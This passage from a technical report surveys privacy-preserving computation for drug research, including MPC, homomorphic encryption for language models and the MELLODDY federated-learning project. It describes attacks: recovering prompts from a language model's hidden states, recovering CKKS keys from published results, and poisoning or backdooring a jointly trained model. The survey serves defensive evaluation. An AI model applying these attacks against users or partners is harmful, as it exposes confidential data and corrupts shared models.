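Two details of the training could make even that limit too optimistic. First, the team set the number of *microbatches* to four. With batches of 16 images, the software therefore averaged the gradients of four images at a time and clipped the averages instead of the individual gradients, which saves memory and time. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to private training, one unusual image can then reverse the direction of a whole average, so its greatest possible effect is 2C rather than C. The noise is then only half as large relative to that effect. Yoginath and his colleagues do not say whether they allowed for this.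 If they did not, the true ε is higher than 9.35, perhaps much higher.

The other detail is how the software chose the images for each batch, which the Oak Ridge team does not state. The usual formulas for ε assume *Poisson sampling*, in which every image has the same independent chance of entering each batch. Most software instead shuffles the images and works through them in order, which is faster. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) found that developers commonly shuffle but report the ε for Poisson sampling, and that the true privacy can be substantially worse. Its analysis covered a single pass through the data, and *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended it to several. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) still describes shuffling as the choice of many large-scale systems.

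### Three servers in one institution's cloud

Secret sharing protects the company only if server A and server B do not pool their shares. In the Oak Ridge study, both servers and the dealer ran in CADES, which belongs to Oak Ridge. For the VGG9 tests, all three ran on the same virtual machine. Anyone who administers that cloud could read the memory of both servers and add the shares together. The company would still have to trust Oak Ridge not to look, much as it does now under a non-disclosure agreement.

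The team ran the servers for VGG16 on three separate virtual machines, so an intruder who broke into just one would find only random-looking numbers. This was also a sensible way to measure the overhead in a feasibility study. But it could not show that a customer would be safe from the laboratory itself.

A real service could let the company run server A while Oak Ridge ran server B. The company would then have no reason to collude, because passing its shares to Oak Ridge would give away its own images. The dealer could still collude with Oak Ridge, however. In the example above, the dealer knows that a is 3 and server B knows that d is 4, so together they can work out that the pixel value is 7. To prevent this, an independent organisation would have to act as dealer, or the two servers would have to generate the triples together, which takes more computing.

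TF Encrypted also assumes that the servers are semi-honest. If server B added 1 to its share of a result, the result would change by 1 and nobody would notice. A malicious server could so make a good sample look like a bad one. TF Encrypted is based on a protocol called SPDZ, which has a defence against this. Damgård, Pastro and colleagues show in their slides on *SPDZ* (2012) how to attach a secret tag to every share, which the other servers check whenever they open a value. Dahl and his co-authors left the tags out of their version.

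Separating the servers makes MPC slower, because they have to wait for each other's messages. Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026), in *Beyond Latency*, argue that it is hard to guarantee that servers in one place under one provider will not collude, so they treat long-distance connections as the normal case. They measured the computing time of a two-server system on GPUs and calculated the network delays for different connections. ResNet-50, an image model, took 2.5 seconds per image on a fast local network, including the preparation of triples. Over a slower long-distance connection with a 70-millisecond round trip, it took 59 seconds.

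Adding organisations, so that more of them would have to collude, also slows the answers. In *Federated Inference* (2026), small networks took less than a second to answer with two parties and several seconds with five, excluding network delay.

### What MPC costs in 2026

MPC seems to have become much faster since Oak Ridge's 46 seconds, with ResNet-50 taking 2.5 seconds, but the comparison is rough because the networks are different and Oak Ridge's servers had no GPUs. Apart from GPUs, much of the progress comes from a better way to compare numbers, called *function secret sharing*. The dealer prepares a pair of keys, one for each server. The servers add a random mask to the secret number and reveal the masked value, and each applies its own key to it. This gives them shares of the answer with very few messages, but they need a new pair of keys for every comparison.

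In *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction*, Pentyala, Golob and colleagues (2026) used this method to win a competition on a problem close to Oak Ridge's, predicting how strongly a drug company's secret molecules will bind to a protein. Their system made 1,000 predictions in 9.2 seconds, with the molecules in batches of 64. Another finalist's system took 2,486 seconds on the same test.

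The winners were fast largely because they designed the model around the weaknesses of MPC. It does most of its computation on the protein, which is public, and makes as few comparisons as possible on the molecule. In their tests, the protected model was as accurate as the unprotected one. The quoted times exclude the dealer's work. On the team's own machines, the dealer took 78 seconds to prepare for 512 predictions, or about 150 milliseconds per prediction, and the servers then needed only 10 milliseconds per prediction.

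The competition also allowed the model's weights to be public. A server can multiply a secret by a public number without contacting the other servers, which eliminates most of the traffic. Each server sent about half a megabyte per prediction, compared with 41.5 megabytes if the weights and the protein had also been secret. Public weights also remove half of the original problem, since a drug company with suitable computers could download the model and run it privately, as Pentyala and her colleagues acknowledge. Oak Ridge wanted to keep its model secret, so 41.5 megabytes is the better guide to the traffic such a service would need.

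Language models require much more computation and data transfer. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports that BERT-large, a language model from 2018, takes about 3 seconds to process 128 tokens (words or parts of words). For that one short text, the servers exchanged 2.4 gigabytes and used up 37 gigabytes of keys, which someone has to generate, deliver and store beforehand. Huang and colleagues found that data transfer makes up most of the price of MPC at a cloud company's rates, so faster processors would not make it much cheaper.

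*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems for private language models and similar networks. It found that the largest conventional model run under full cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). That record dates from 2024, while the largest public models have passed a trillion parameters. For a model of 70 billion parameters, the review projects that the fastest MPC method would take almost two minutes per token, compared with tens of milliseconds without protection, and would use about 1.4 terabytes of keys. Some methods that mix MPC with homomorphic encryption need no dealer, but the review projects that one of them would take more than two hours per token.

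Das and colleagues also warn against ranking such results, because they found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems in their review had used conditions similar enough for a direct comparison. Some researchers leave out the preparation, as in the drug competition, and others assume a very fast network or protect only the customer's input. The Oak Ridge team did unusually well here because it measured protected and unprotected answers on the same cloud and reported processor time, memory and traffic as well as speed.

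A customer cannot add this protection alone because every cryptographic method of this kind requires the model's provider to run the protocol, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). Oak Ridge could do so for its customers. Buckmaster and Alpöge could not have used MPC with Codex unless OpenAI had offered it.

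## Language models run on encrypted text

The Oak Ridge design needed at least two servers whose operators did not pool their shares. Homomorphic encryption needs only one server, which never holds the key. But it produces answers very slowly, and researchers have made it work only for fairly small language models.

### One query from start to finish

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built THEMIS, an open-source system of this kind for Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Suppose a laboratory wants to ask the model about an unpatented compound. The laboratory's own computer splits the question into tokens and uses a table to convert each token into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. It encrypts the embeddings with a secret key that never leaves the laboratory, then sends them to the server with *evaluation keys*, which help the server calculate with the encrypted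 numbers but do not let it decrypt anything.

The server holds the model's weights in readable form. It runs all 32 layers on the encrypted numbers, and everything it derives from the question stays encrypted. It then returns an encrypted result that only the laboratory can decrypt. The server learns the length of the question but not its content.

### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Nearly all recent systems of this type use CKKS, an encryption scheme that Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song published in 2017. CKKS is approximate, so decrypted results contain small errors, similar to rounding errors. Neural networks usually tolerate these.

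Real CKKS works with polynomials, but ordinary numbers are enough to show the idea. Let the secret key be s = 123, and let all calculations be modulo 100,000. The laboratory multiplies each value by a scale of 100 to keep two decimal places. To encrypt 3.5, it takes 350, picks a random number a = 4,321 and a small random error of 2 (the *noise*), and calculates

b = 350 + 2 − 4,321 × 123 = 68,869 (modulo 100,000).

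The encrypted value, or *ciphertext*, is the pair (4,321, 68,869). The laboratory decrypts it by calculating b + a·s, which gives 352, or 3.52 after dividing by the scale. (Anyone could break this miniature version by trying every key. A real key is a polynomial that typically has 65,536 coefficients.)

Suppose the laboratory also encrypts 1.2, with a = 2,500 and an error of −1, as (2,500, 92,619). The server can add the two ciphertexts part by part to get (6,821, 61,488), which decrypts to 4.71, close to the true sum of 4.7.

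To multiply this sum by a weight of 2, the server multiplies both parts by 200, which is 2 at the scale of 100. The result has a scale of 100 × 100, so the server divides both parts and the modulus by 100 to return to a scale of 100. This leaves (642, 976) modulo 1,000, which decrypts to 9.42 instead of 9.4.

The modulus has fallen from 100,000 to 1,000, and one more multiplication would reduce it to 10, which is too small to hold an answer. A ciphertext therefore allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row, called its *levels*. Multiplying two ciphertexts also uses a level, and it takes longer because the server must use an evaluation key to return the product to the usual form.

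A real ciphertext holds many values, typically 32,768, in positions called slots. One addition or multiplication acts on every slot, which saves much work. But the server cannot take out a single value, so to combine values in different slots it has to *rotate* the whole list. To add up the slots (1, 2, 3, 4), it rotates them by two places to get (3, 4, 1, 2) and adds this to the original list, which gives (4, 6, 4, 6). It then rotates that result by one place and adds again to get (10, 10, 10, 10).

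In *EncFormer*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) timed these operations on an Nvidia A100 GPU, using ciphertexts with 16 levels. An addition took 0.07 milliseconds, and multiplying by an unencrypted number took 0.36. Multiplying two ciphertexts took 2.65 milliseconds, and a rotation took almost as long. Designers therefore put much of their effort into *packing*, which means choosing which value goes into which slot. Fan and colleagues developed a packing that let the server prepare each weight once and reuse it, which cut the time for a 128-token input from 1,652 seconds to 366 on the same GPU.

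When a ciphertext runs out of levels, the server restores some of them by *bootstrapping*. In the miniature example, calculating b + a·s for (642, 976) gives 79,942, and reducing this modulo 1,000 gives 942. If the server simply went back to the larger modulus of 100,000, the laboratory would get 79,942 instead. Bootstrapping returns to a large modulus and then removes the surplus 79,000 without decrypting anything. It uses a polynomial that approximates a sine wave, because a wave that repeats every 1,000 has the same value at 942 and at 79,942. (Real systems keep the values small compared with the modulus, because a sine wave is almost a straight line only near zero.)

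Bootstrapping is slow and uses up some of the levels it restores. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) reports that each bootstrap takes 368 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100, a newer GPU, and leaves 13 levels for useful work. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 19 milliseconds per bootstrap on an H100 with different software and settings.

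### Turning a transformer into polynomials

Work on encrypted neural networks began with models much simpler than language models. In *CryptoNets* (2016), Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues ran a small network on encrypted images of handwritten digits. They replaced its nonlinear functions with squaring, which takes a single multiplication, and the network was shallow enough not to need bootstrapping.

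Modern language models are transformers, which have many more layers and use functions that are harder to replace. In each layer, a step called attention measures how relevant the tokens are to one another, and a function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each layer also uses a smooth curve such as GELU, which plays the same role as ReLU, and a normalisation step that keeps the numbers at a similar size. These functions involve exponentials, division and square roots. CKKS can only add, multiply and rotate, so the server has to approximate the functions with polynomials.

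A more accurate polynomial usually has a higher degree, which takes more levels. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of levels for a polynomial of degree d as log₂(d + 1), rounded up. A degree-7 polynomial therefore takes three. The server has x² after one multiplication, x³ and x⁴ after two in a row, and x⁷ = x³ · x⁴ after three. The degree-128 polynomial that Park and colleagues use for part of softmax takes eight levels.

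Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026), in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, explain a common way of calculating softmax. For the exponential, the server can use

eˣ ≈ (1 + x/128)¹²⁸,

which takes seven squarings in a row. At x = 1 it gives 2.708 instead of 2.718. For division, the server starts from a rough guess g for 1/a and repeatedly replaces it with g·(2 − a·g). If a is 4 and the first guess is 0.2, the next guesses are 0.24 and 0.2496, close to the true value of 0.25. Each round uses two levels, so one exponential and two rounds of division take up 11 of the 13 levels that Kanpak and Unat have between bootstraps.

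Polynomials also work only within a chosen range. In Llama-2-7B, a few numbers inside the model are far larger than the rest, and a polynomial covering them all would need a very high degree. Park and colleagues start every prompt with a few fixed tokens that absorb the most extreme values, and they transform the weights to spread the remaining large values over many positions. Together these changes reduced the range from about 2,400 to 6 without retraining the model.

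Fan and colleagues use the same two changes and set their ranges by running the model on sample text. They warn that future inputs may still fall outside these ranges, so they add safety margins and checks. A laboratory that wants to ask about chemical formulas or instrument readings would benefit from testing the polynomials on similar text first, because results from ordinary English may not apply.

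Some designers avoid high-degree polynomials by replacing softmax and the other functions with simpler ones and retraining the model. *GPU Acceleration of TFHE-Based High-Precision Nonlinear Layers for Encrypted LLM Inference* (2026) avoids them by using another encryption scheme, TFHE, which lets the server look up exact values in a table while they are encrypted.

### Speeds in 2025 and 2026

In the survey *SoK*, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) counted 20 CKKS systems that run language models from start to finish, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Earlier surveys had concluded that homomorphic encryption could not handle the models' nonlinear functions at all. But only a fifth of the systems both run a standard, unmodified model and encrypt the whole prompt. The researchers also concluded that encrypted models, at about 10,000 times slower than unprotected ones, are too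 slow for many uses in which a person is waiting for the answer. Most of the researchers work for Duality Technologies, a privacy-technology company, so they had little reason to be too pessimistic.

The systems are getting faster quickly. In 2025, THOR took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base, a small model from 2018, on 128 encrypted tokens. Later that year, *Tricycle* (Lim, Kalagi and colleagues, 2025) reported 100.5 seconds. In November 2026, You and colleagues ran THOR's method on the same type of GPU in 24.6 seconds, so the 24-fold speedup over THOR's original time came entirely from better software.

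| Source | Model | Input | Hardware | Time | Traffic during the computation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | BERT-Base | 128 tokens | one A100 | 24.6 s | none | – |
| Zhu and colleagues (encryption and MPC) | BERT-Base | 128 tokens | one A100 | 2.1 min on a fast local network, 8.9 min on a slow long-distance one | about 2.4 GB | 91.8% on a sentiment test, compared with 92.4% unprotected |
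| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens | one H100 | 94.5 s | none | final numbers off by about 0.035% |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 4,096 tokens, the last 128 encrypted | eight RTX 4090s | 85 s for the prompt, then 33 s per token | none | no loss in a simulation |

These times do not all measure the same thing. Park and colleagues timed a single layer and multiplied by 32, and most of their prompt was not encrypted. A mostly unencrypted prompt suits a laboratory that wants to give the model ten pages of published background and then ask one secret question, although the server would see from the background what the laboratory is working on. Zhu and colleagues timed the computation but calculated the network delays from the amount of data and the number of messages. The times for encryption alone leave out the client's work, such as encrypting the question. The accuracy figures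 are even harder to compare, because one comes from a test of finished answers, another from the numbers inside the model, and the last from a simulation without encryption.

Some reported times are shorter than a single user would wait, because they are the total time for a batch divided by the number of inputs. *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.36 minutes per input on this basis. *LEAF* (2025), which shares four of *MOAI*'s eight authors, puts earlier systems at more than five hours for a batch of 32 inputs. That averages roughly ten minutes per input, but a user with one question would wait more than five hours.

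The fastest results also cover only reading the prompt. To write an answer, a model has to choose a token, add it to the text and run again, repeating this for each token. The client can decrypt the scores for the possible next tokens, choose one and send it back encrypted, but then it has to stay online. Kanpak and Unat found that this would take 4.72 hours for 16 tokens with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with fewer than 200 million parameters.

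They built a system in which the server also chooses each token under encryption, so the client can disconnect until the whole answer is ready. Reading the prompt took 4,630 seconds on one H100, and each further token took 544 seconds, about 394 of which went to 1,072 bootstraps at 368 milliseconds each. Park and colleagues report a much faster 33 seconds per token, but their figure does not include choosing the token. Even at that speed, a 200-token answer would take nearly two hours.

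In larger models, multiplying by the weights can take longer than bootstrapping. *MOAI* breaks down the time for one token of Llama-3-8B. The listed steps of a layer take about 24 seconds in total, including 18 seconds to multiply by the weights of the feed-forward part (the part of a layer that follows attention) and less than four seconds for bootstrapping.

Adding GPUs helps only up to a point, because the GPUs spend part of their time exchanging data and some steps have to wait for others. You et al. ran Llama-3-8B in 25.3 seconds on eight H100s, which is 3.7 times as fast as on one. Moving data is slow even within one GPU, because the evaluation keys and prepared weights are so large. The RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, can do about three times as much whole-number arithmetic per second as the H100, but the H100 is faster at the steps that read these keys and weights from memory. According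 to *Zephyr* (Seo and Min, 2026), most CKKS software also uses 64-bit numbers, while modern GPUs work best with 32-bit ones.

A dedicated chip could avoid both problems. BTS and ARK, both published in 2022, are designs for custom chips. ARK generates some data as required and reuses keys between operations, which should reduce the load on memory. Systems such as FAB and Poseidon use FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure. You et al. prefer GPUs because they are already on sale and easy to program, whereas somebody would first have to pay to manufacture a custom chip.

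### Sharing the work with the client

MPC handles nonlinear functions well but needs a lot of traffic, while homomorphic encryption is good at multiplying by readable weights, so hybrid systems use each for what it does best. In the system by Zhu and colleagues, the server does the large multiplications on CKKS ciphertexts. Before a softmax, it adds a random mask to the encrypted values and sends them to the client, which decrypts them and gets only random-looking numbers. The client's masked values and the server's mask are two secret shares of the true values, like those in the Oak Ridge study, and the two sides use them to calculate the softmax by MPC. The client then encrypts its share of the result and sends it back, and the server adds its own share to the ciphertext.

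The new ciphertext has a full set of levels, so this system never needs bootstrapping. But the client has to take part throughout, and the exchanges add up to about 2.4 gigabytes for one short text. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) also found in *Breaking the Layer Barrier* that switching between the two methods causes much of the traffic in hybrids.

When Zhu and colleagues compared their hybrid with THOR using similar software for both, the hybrid was 3.5 times as fast on a fast local network. Seven months later, You and colleagues ran THOR's method in about a fifth of the hybrid's best time. Their result removes much of the reason to accept the hybrid's gigabytes of traffic, especially over a slow connection. It does not show that encryption alone is faster, because the hybrid would probably gain from better software too.

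Zama, a company that makes encryption software, describes a simpler division of labour in its documentation, *Inference*. The client runs attention and the other nonlinear steps on unencrypted numbers, and the server only multiplies encrypted numbers by its weights. They exchange about 2 to 18 megabytes per token, depending on the model. This division keeps the client's text secret but puts the weights at risk, because the client knows the input and output of each multiplication and, with enough examples, can solve linear equations for the weights. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, about 4,096 different tokens would be enough, apart from rounding errors.

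### What encryption leaves unprotected

The server could run a different model, and the client would still decrypt a normal-looking answer. Fan and colleagues explicitly assume that the server follows the protocol. A zero-knowledge proof could rule out such a substitution, but it would make an already slow computation slower.

The host can also read the weights. Fan and colleagues treat them as public, which makes sense for an open model such as Llama. Their design also gives the client the embedding table, which for Llama-3-8B contains about 525 million numbers, or more than 6% of the model. A company with a secret model would have to reveal that table to every customer or find another way to encode the text.

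Hiding the rest of the weights from a malicious client is harder in a hybrid, where the client takes part in every layer. Zhu and colleagues assume that the client is semi-honest. A malicious client could send false values partway through and learn about the weights from how the answer changes. With any of these systems, it could also try to extract the model from the answers alone.

CKKS has a weakness of its own, which Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio published in 2021. A decrypted CKKS result includes the noise, and anyone who has both this exact result and the ciphertext may be able to work out the key. The miniature example shows how. The server holds the ciphertext (6,821, 61,488). If the laboratory publishes the exact result, 4.71, the server knows that

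61,488 + 6,821·s = 471 (modulo 100,000),

and the only solution is s = 123. The server could then decrypt every other query that used the same key.

This matters for research because a laboratory might well publish a table of predicted properties with all their decimal places. Kanpak and Unat avoid the attack in the simplest way, by never letting the server see decrypted results. If the laboratory has to publish them, it can first add fresh random noise large enough to hide the original noise. Publishing only the words of an answer is probably much safer than publishing raw numbers, because choosing a word discards the small errors.

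Researchers often want a model to search a collection of documents before it answers, and that search needs protection too. Another survey, *SoK* (Yaluhin, 2026), found no design that keeps such a system confidential from query to answer.

### Scrambling instead of encrypting

Because encryption is so slow, some designers instead scramble the intermediate values a model computes. *PermLLM* (2024) uses secret sharing for much of the computation. For the nonlinear functions, it shuffles the values and reveals them to one party, which can then compute the functions at normal speed. Its designers admit that this is not provably secure but argue that it leaks very little, partly because the attention scores can be shuffled in more than 2¹¹⁷ ways.

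*Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker does not need to try all those orders. The paper assumes that the attacker has the model's weights, as anyone does with an open model, and sees the hidden states from one layer. Most language models process text from left to right, so the first hidden state depends only on the first token. The attacker runs the model on every token in the model's vocabulary and picks the one whose hidden state matches. With that token fixed, the attacker tries every possible second token, and continues this way to the end of the prompt.

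For a model with Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, an attacker guessing a whole 50-token prompt at once would have to search 128,256⁵⁰ possibilities. Guessing one token at a time takes at most 50 × 128,256, or about 6.4 million, guesses. An earlier version of the paper, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), describes how to make the attack faster. The attacker uses a language model to rank possible next tokens and tries the most likely first, which usually takes only about 100 guesses per position and around two minutes for a 50-token prompt. Different computers produce slightly different hidden states from the same text, so the attacker accepts a close match rather than an exact one.

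The team tested this on 1,000 prompts at six layers of two open models. It recovered every prompt perfectly from Google's Gemma 2 and at least 99.7% of them from Llama 3.1.

Shuffling does not prevent the attack, because it reorders the numbers without changing them. An attacker can, for example, sort both the shuffled hidden state and each candidate before comparing them. Ritual, the company where the research team worked, says on its *Cascade* page that the attack broke PermLLM and two similar schemes, STIP and Centaur. The published paper reports that the attack also works against several defences that add noise.

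*PermLLM* had considered an attacker who compares shuffled values with those from every possible input, but assumed that this would take an impossible amount of computing. It also gives the shuffled values to the user rather than the model's provider. The user already knows the prompt, so the attack reveals nothing new. The attack becomes dangerous when a user without a suitable computer hires another company to take the user's place, which is the situation Thomas and colleagues studied.

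Splitting a model between the user's computer and a server creates a similar problem, because the server receives hidden states. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) also recovered text from these states. In *From Prompts to Responses*, Gu, Ye and Liu (2026) found that split models can leak answers as well as prompts.

New scrambling schemes continue to appear, including *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (2026). Thomas and colleagues also proposed one, called Cascade, which divides the tokens among several machines so that no single machine has all the hidden states. They found that it withstood their own attack and earlier ones. This is much weaker evidence than a proof, because PermLLM had also seemed safe against the attacks its designers considered.

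## Drug companies training a shared model: MELLODDY and its successors

From 2019 to 2022, ten competing drug companies trained a model together in a European project called MELLODDY, without showing one another their data. None of them had enough data to train a very good model alone. Each had spent decades testing molecules and treated the results as trade secrets, because patents did not yet cover most of the molecules.

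The companies in MELLODDY used federated learning, in which participants exchange model updates but not their data. Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022) describe the platform in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*. They explain that the project did not use MPC or homomorphic encryption for the whole computation because both would have been too slow for so much data.

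### One round of training

The model predicts how a molecule will behave in an assay, a laboratory test of, for example, whether the molecule blocks a certain protein. Its input is a *fingerprint*, a list of about 32,000 zeros and ones that roughly records which small chemical fragments the molecule contains.

The network's *trunk* turns the fingerprint into a shorter list of numbers describing the molecule, and its *head* turns those numbers into predictions, one for each assay. All ten companies shared the trunk, but each kept its own head private because a list of a company's assays could reveal which diseases it was working on.

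A round went as follows:

1. Each company ran a batch of its molecules through the trunk and its own head, compared the predictions with its measurements, and calculated the gradients.
2. It used the head's gradients immediately to adjust its head.
3. It disguised the trunk's gradients with random numbers and sent them to a central server.
4. The server added up the ten contributions and returned the total.
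5. Each company made the same change to its copy of the trunk, so the ten copies stayed identical.

A better-known method, federated averaging, lets each participant train for many steps before a server averages the results. That reduces traffic but can make the model less accurate. The MELLODDY companies instead combined their gradients after every batch, so the calculation was close to training the same trunk and heads on a single computer with all the data.

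A round took two to ten minutes, according to the times Oldenhof and colleagues report. Training a model took about 20 passes through the data, each with 50 or 80 rounds, which adds up to between a day and a half and 11 days.

The platform ran on Amazon's cloud, where each drug company had its own account that only its own staff could enter. Owkin, an AI company, ran the central server, and Kubermatic, a software company, ran the account that managed software versions and billing. Before uploading anything, the drug companies removed the original chemical structures and assay names, leaving fingerprints and numbered columns of results. An outside firm audited the platform, and at least three of the drug companies had to review every later change to the code.

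The data left the companies' buildings, but each company controlled the cloud account that held its data. The random numbers hid the updates from Owkin and rivals, but they did not hide a company's data from Amazon, which the companies had to trust as other cloud customers do.

### Adding up updates that nobody can read

The method for disguising the gradients is called *secure aggregation*. Suppose that three companies, A, B and C, want to change one weight by 5, 2 and 9. Each pair first agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. A and B choose 10, A and C choose 4, and B and C choose 7. One member of each pair adds the mask and the other subtracts it:

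- A sends 5 + 10 + 4 = 19
- B sends 2 − 10 + 7 = −1
- C sends 9 − 4 − 7 = −2

The server adds these and gets 16, which is also the sum of 5, 2 and 9. Every mask appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel. (Real systems calculate modulo a large number, as in secret sharing, so that a masked update gives no hint of the original. They also need new masks for every weight in every round.)

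MELLODDY added another mask, which all the companies knew and Owkin did not. If that mask were 100, the server would receive 119, 99 and 98 and return 316, and the companies would subtract 300. Owkin could then do the addition without learning even the total.

Collusion can still defeat the method. If A and B collude, they can subtract their own updates from the total of 16 and find C's 9. With ten companies, nine would have to collude to expose the tenth. If Owkin had colluded with a single company, it would have learned the total but not the other companies' separate updates.

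Changes in membership are also dangerous. If C left, the total might fall from 16 to about 7, and the difference would reveal something about C's data. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest handling this by contract, for instance by letting companies join or leave only in groups. They left out the part of the usual protocol that repairs the total when a participant drops out, because every company had to stay connected anyway.

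The masks also made it harder to send less data. Many gradients were zero, but a company that left out its zeros would have revealed which gradients were zero. Instead, the companies used a shared random seed so that they all picked the same subset of weights each time, and they sent only the gradients for those weights.

### What the ten companies gained

The project's results paper, *MELLODDY* (Heyndrickx and colleagues, 2022), reports more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million molecules in more than 40,000 assays. Most of the measurements came from quick screening at a single concentration and served only as extra training material. About 100 million came from the assays the companies wanted to predict.

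The companies tested the models on molecules kept out of training. They split the training and test molecules by chemical family, so a model could not score well just because a test molecule closely resembled one in its training data. The blog review *Paper comment* (2023), whose author once worked under the project's leader, calls this much more realistic than choosing test molecules at random.

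To compare very different assays, the project measured the shared model's improvement as a percentage of the gap between the score of a company's own model and a perfect score. For classification (active or inactive), the score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model finds active molecules with few false alarms. The typical shared model closed 4% of the gap. The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives the scores of the companies' own models as 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1. A company that started at 0.70 would therefore have reached about 0.712.

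For regression, which predicts the strength of an effect, the score was R², the share of the variation that the model explains. The shared model closed 2% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The companies' own models scored between 0.3 and 0.4, so a typical score might have risen from 0.35 to 0.363.

The last measure, conformal efficiency, is the share of molecules for which the model can give a definite label at a chosen error rate. Oldenhof and colleagues report a typical gain of 10%, the cancer review gives 12% and *Paper comment* gives 5.5%. All three could be right if they express the gain differently. For example, a rise from 45% to 50.5% is a gain of 5.5 percentage points, which is 12% of the starting value and 10% of the gap between 45% and 100%.

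*Paper comment* argues that even 5.5% matters because it means definite predictions for another 55,000 molecules in every million. Most of those predictions were that a molecule is inactive, which can save a laboratory some pointless tests but does not identify a drug. The promised error rate holds only if the new molecules resemble the ones used to calibrate the model, and drug companies often look for molecules that don't resemble earlier ones.

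These improvements are small for such a huge dataset. The companies may have had little to learn from one another about particular assays, which is a likelier cause than secure aggregation, since aggregation returns the true total. The companies seldom use the same test protocols, and each treated every assay as a separate task in its private head, so nobody could merge two companies' results for the same protein. The platform allowed a shared head for standard commercial tests, such as safety panels, if companies agreed to reveal that they used them.

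The gains were markedly larger for safety panels and for pharmacokinetics, which is how the body absorbs, distributes and removes a drug. This is useful because every company has to predict these properties, whatever disease it works on. More data kept improving the models, but with diminishing gains.

Computing in the third year cost $1.189 million, or roughly $119,000 per company, which is very little in an industry that spends billions on successful drugs. The results for safety and pharmacokinetics seem well worth that cost. It is less clear whether they were worth three years of staff time, since an error by one company could create work for all the others. All ten companies reported benefits and said they intended to use the models, but better model scores do not by themselves show that the models will lead to better drugs.

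The benefits were also uneven. Andrew Buchanan, formerly of AstraZeneca, said that companies that contributed a lot of data benefited less than those that contributed little (Amsen, 2026, *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*). Secure aggregation makes this hard to correct because it hides each company's updates, so nobody can easily work out how much they helped or what the company should be paid for them.

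### What an update gives away

The masks were necessary because a gradient can contain a copy of the data. For a unit in the trunk's first layer, the gradient of the weights is the fingerprint multiplied by a single number, which depends on the error. If a tiny fingerprint is (0, 1, 0, 0, 1) and the number is 0.3, the gradient is (0, 0.3, 0, 0, 0.3), and anyone who sees it can read off the fingerprint from the nonzero positions.

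Rebuilding training data from gradients in this way is called *gradient inversion*. It becomes harder when an update combines many molecules, because their gradients overlap. In that case, an attacker can guess the inputs, calculate the gradient they would produce and adjust the guesses until that gradient matches the real one. If a company in MELLODDY divided about two million molecules into 50 batches, each batch would have held tens of thousands, and separating them all would be extremely difficult.

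A rival could already have a molecule in mind and want to know only whether a competitor has tested it. Membership inference attacks try to determine this. Oldenhof and colleagues report that such an attack is more than 90% accurate when the attacker has a single company's update. They focused on it because it is the most basic attack, and they reasoned that if it failed, attacks that try to recover more would probably fail too. Because it succeeded, the companies' secrecy depended heavily on the masks.

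With the masks in place, a company could still run the attack on the combined update or on the trunk. It might learn that somebody had tested the molecule, but not who. This protection is weaker if only one competitor is known to work on that kind of chemistry. Differential privacy, which the Oak Ridge team used, would have limited this leak as well, but the project found that it reduced accuracy too much.

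### What a participant can corrupt

In a *poisoning* attack, a participant sends false updates or trains on false data. Suppose C sends −40 instead of 9. The total becomes −33, and all the companies move the weight in the wrong direction. A server that could see 5, 2 and −40 might reject the last number, or use the median, 2, which one false value cannot shift far. Under secure aggregation, the server sees only masked numbers and can do neither, because the masks cancel only in the sum.

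A careful attacker would avoid such a conspicuous number. It could instead plant a *backdoor*, which makes the model behave normally except when the input has a feature the attacker chose. A backdoored safety model might classify every molecule with a certain fragment as harmless and still do well in ordinary tests.

The MELLODDY team analysed only semi-honest companies. It argued that a company that wanted a good model had no real reason to manipulate its data, because doing so could damage its own model more than anyone else's. This argument is convincing for such a company, but less so for an intruder in a company's account, or for a company that is content with its own model and would like its rivals to have a worse one.

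Honest mistakes are probably the greater danger. Each company converted its own units before training, and a company that made an error would unknowingly send harmful updates, hidden by the same masks. The companies tried to prevent this with a common manual and shared software that ran on each company's premises and checked that the values were plausible.

Some defences work without removing the masks. Each participant can attach a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden update is no larger than an agreed size. With a limit of 10, the worst C could send is −10, which would make the total −3. This is much better than −33, but it still has the wrong sign, and a patient attacker can stay under the limit in every round. The server could also add up two groups of five companies separately and compare the totals, although each company would then be hidden among five instead of ten. Or each company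 could test the new trunk on its own reserved molecules and object if the results suddenly got worse. This should catch crude sabotage and large unit errors, but it would miss a backdoor unless the reserved molecules triggered it.

### The OpenFold3 consortium

The most ambitious successor so far trains OpenFold3, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins and how small molecules fit into them. The model comes from Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, the main public archive has more than 240,000 protein structures, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or experimental drug. Drug companies have many more that they have never published.

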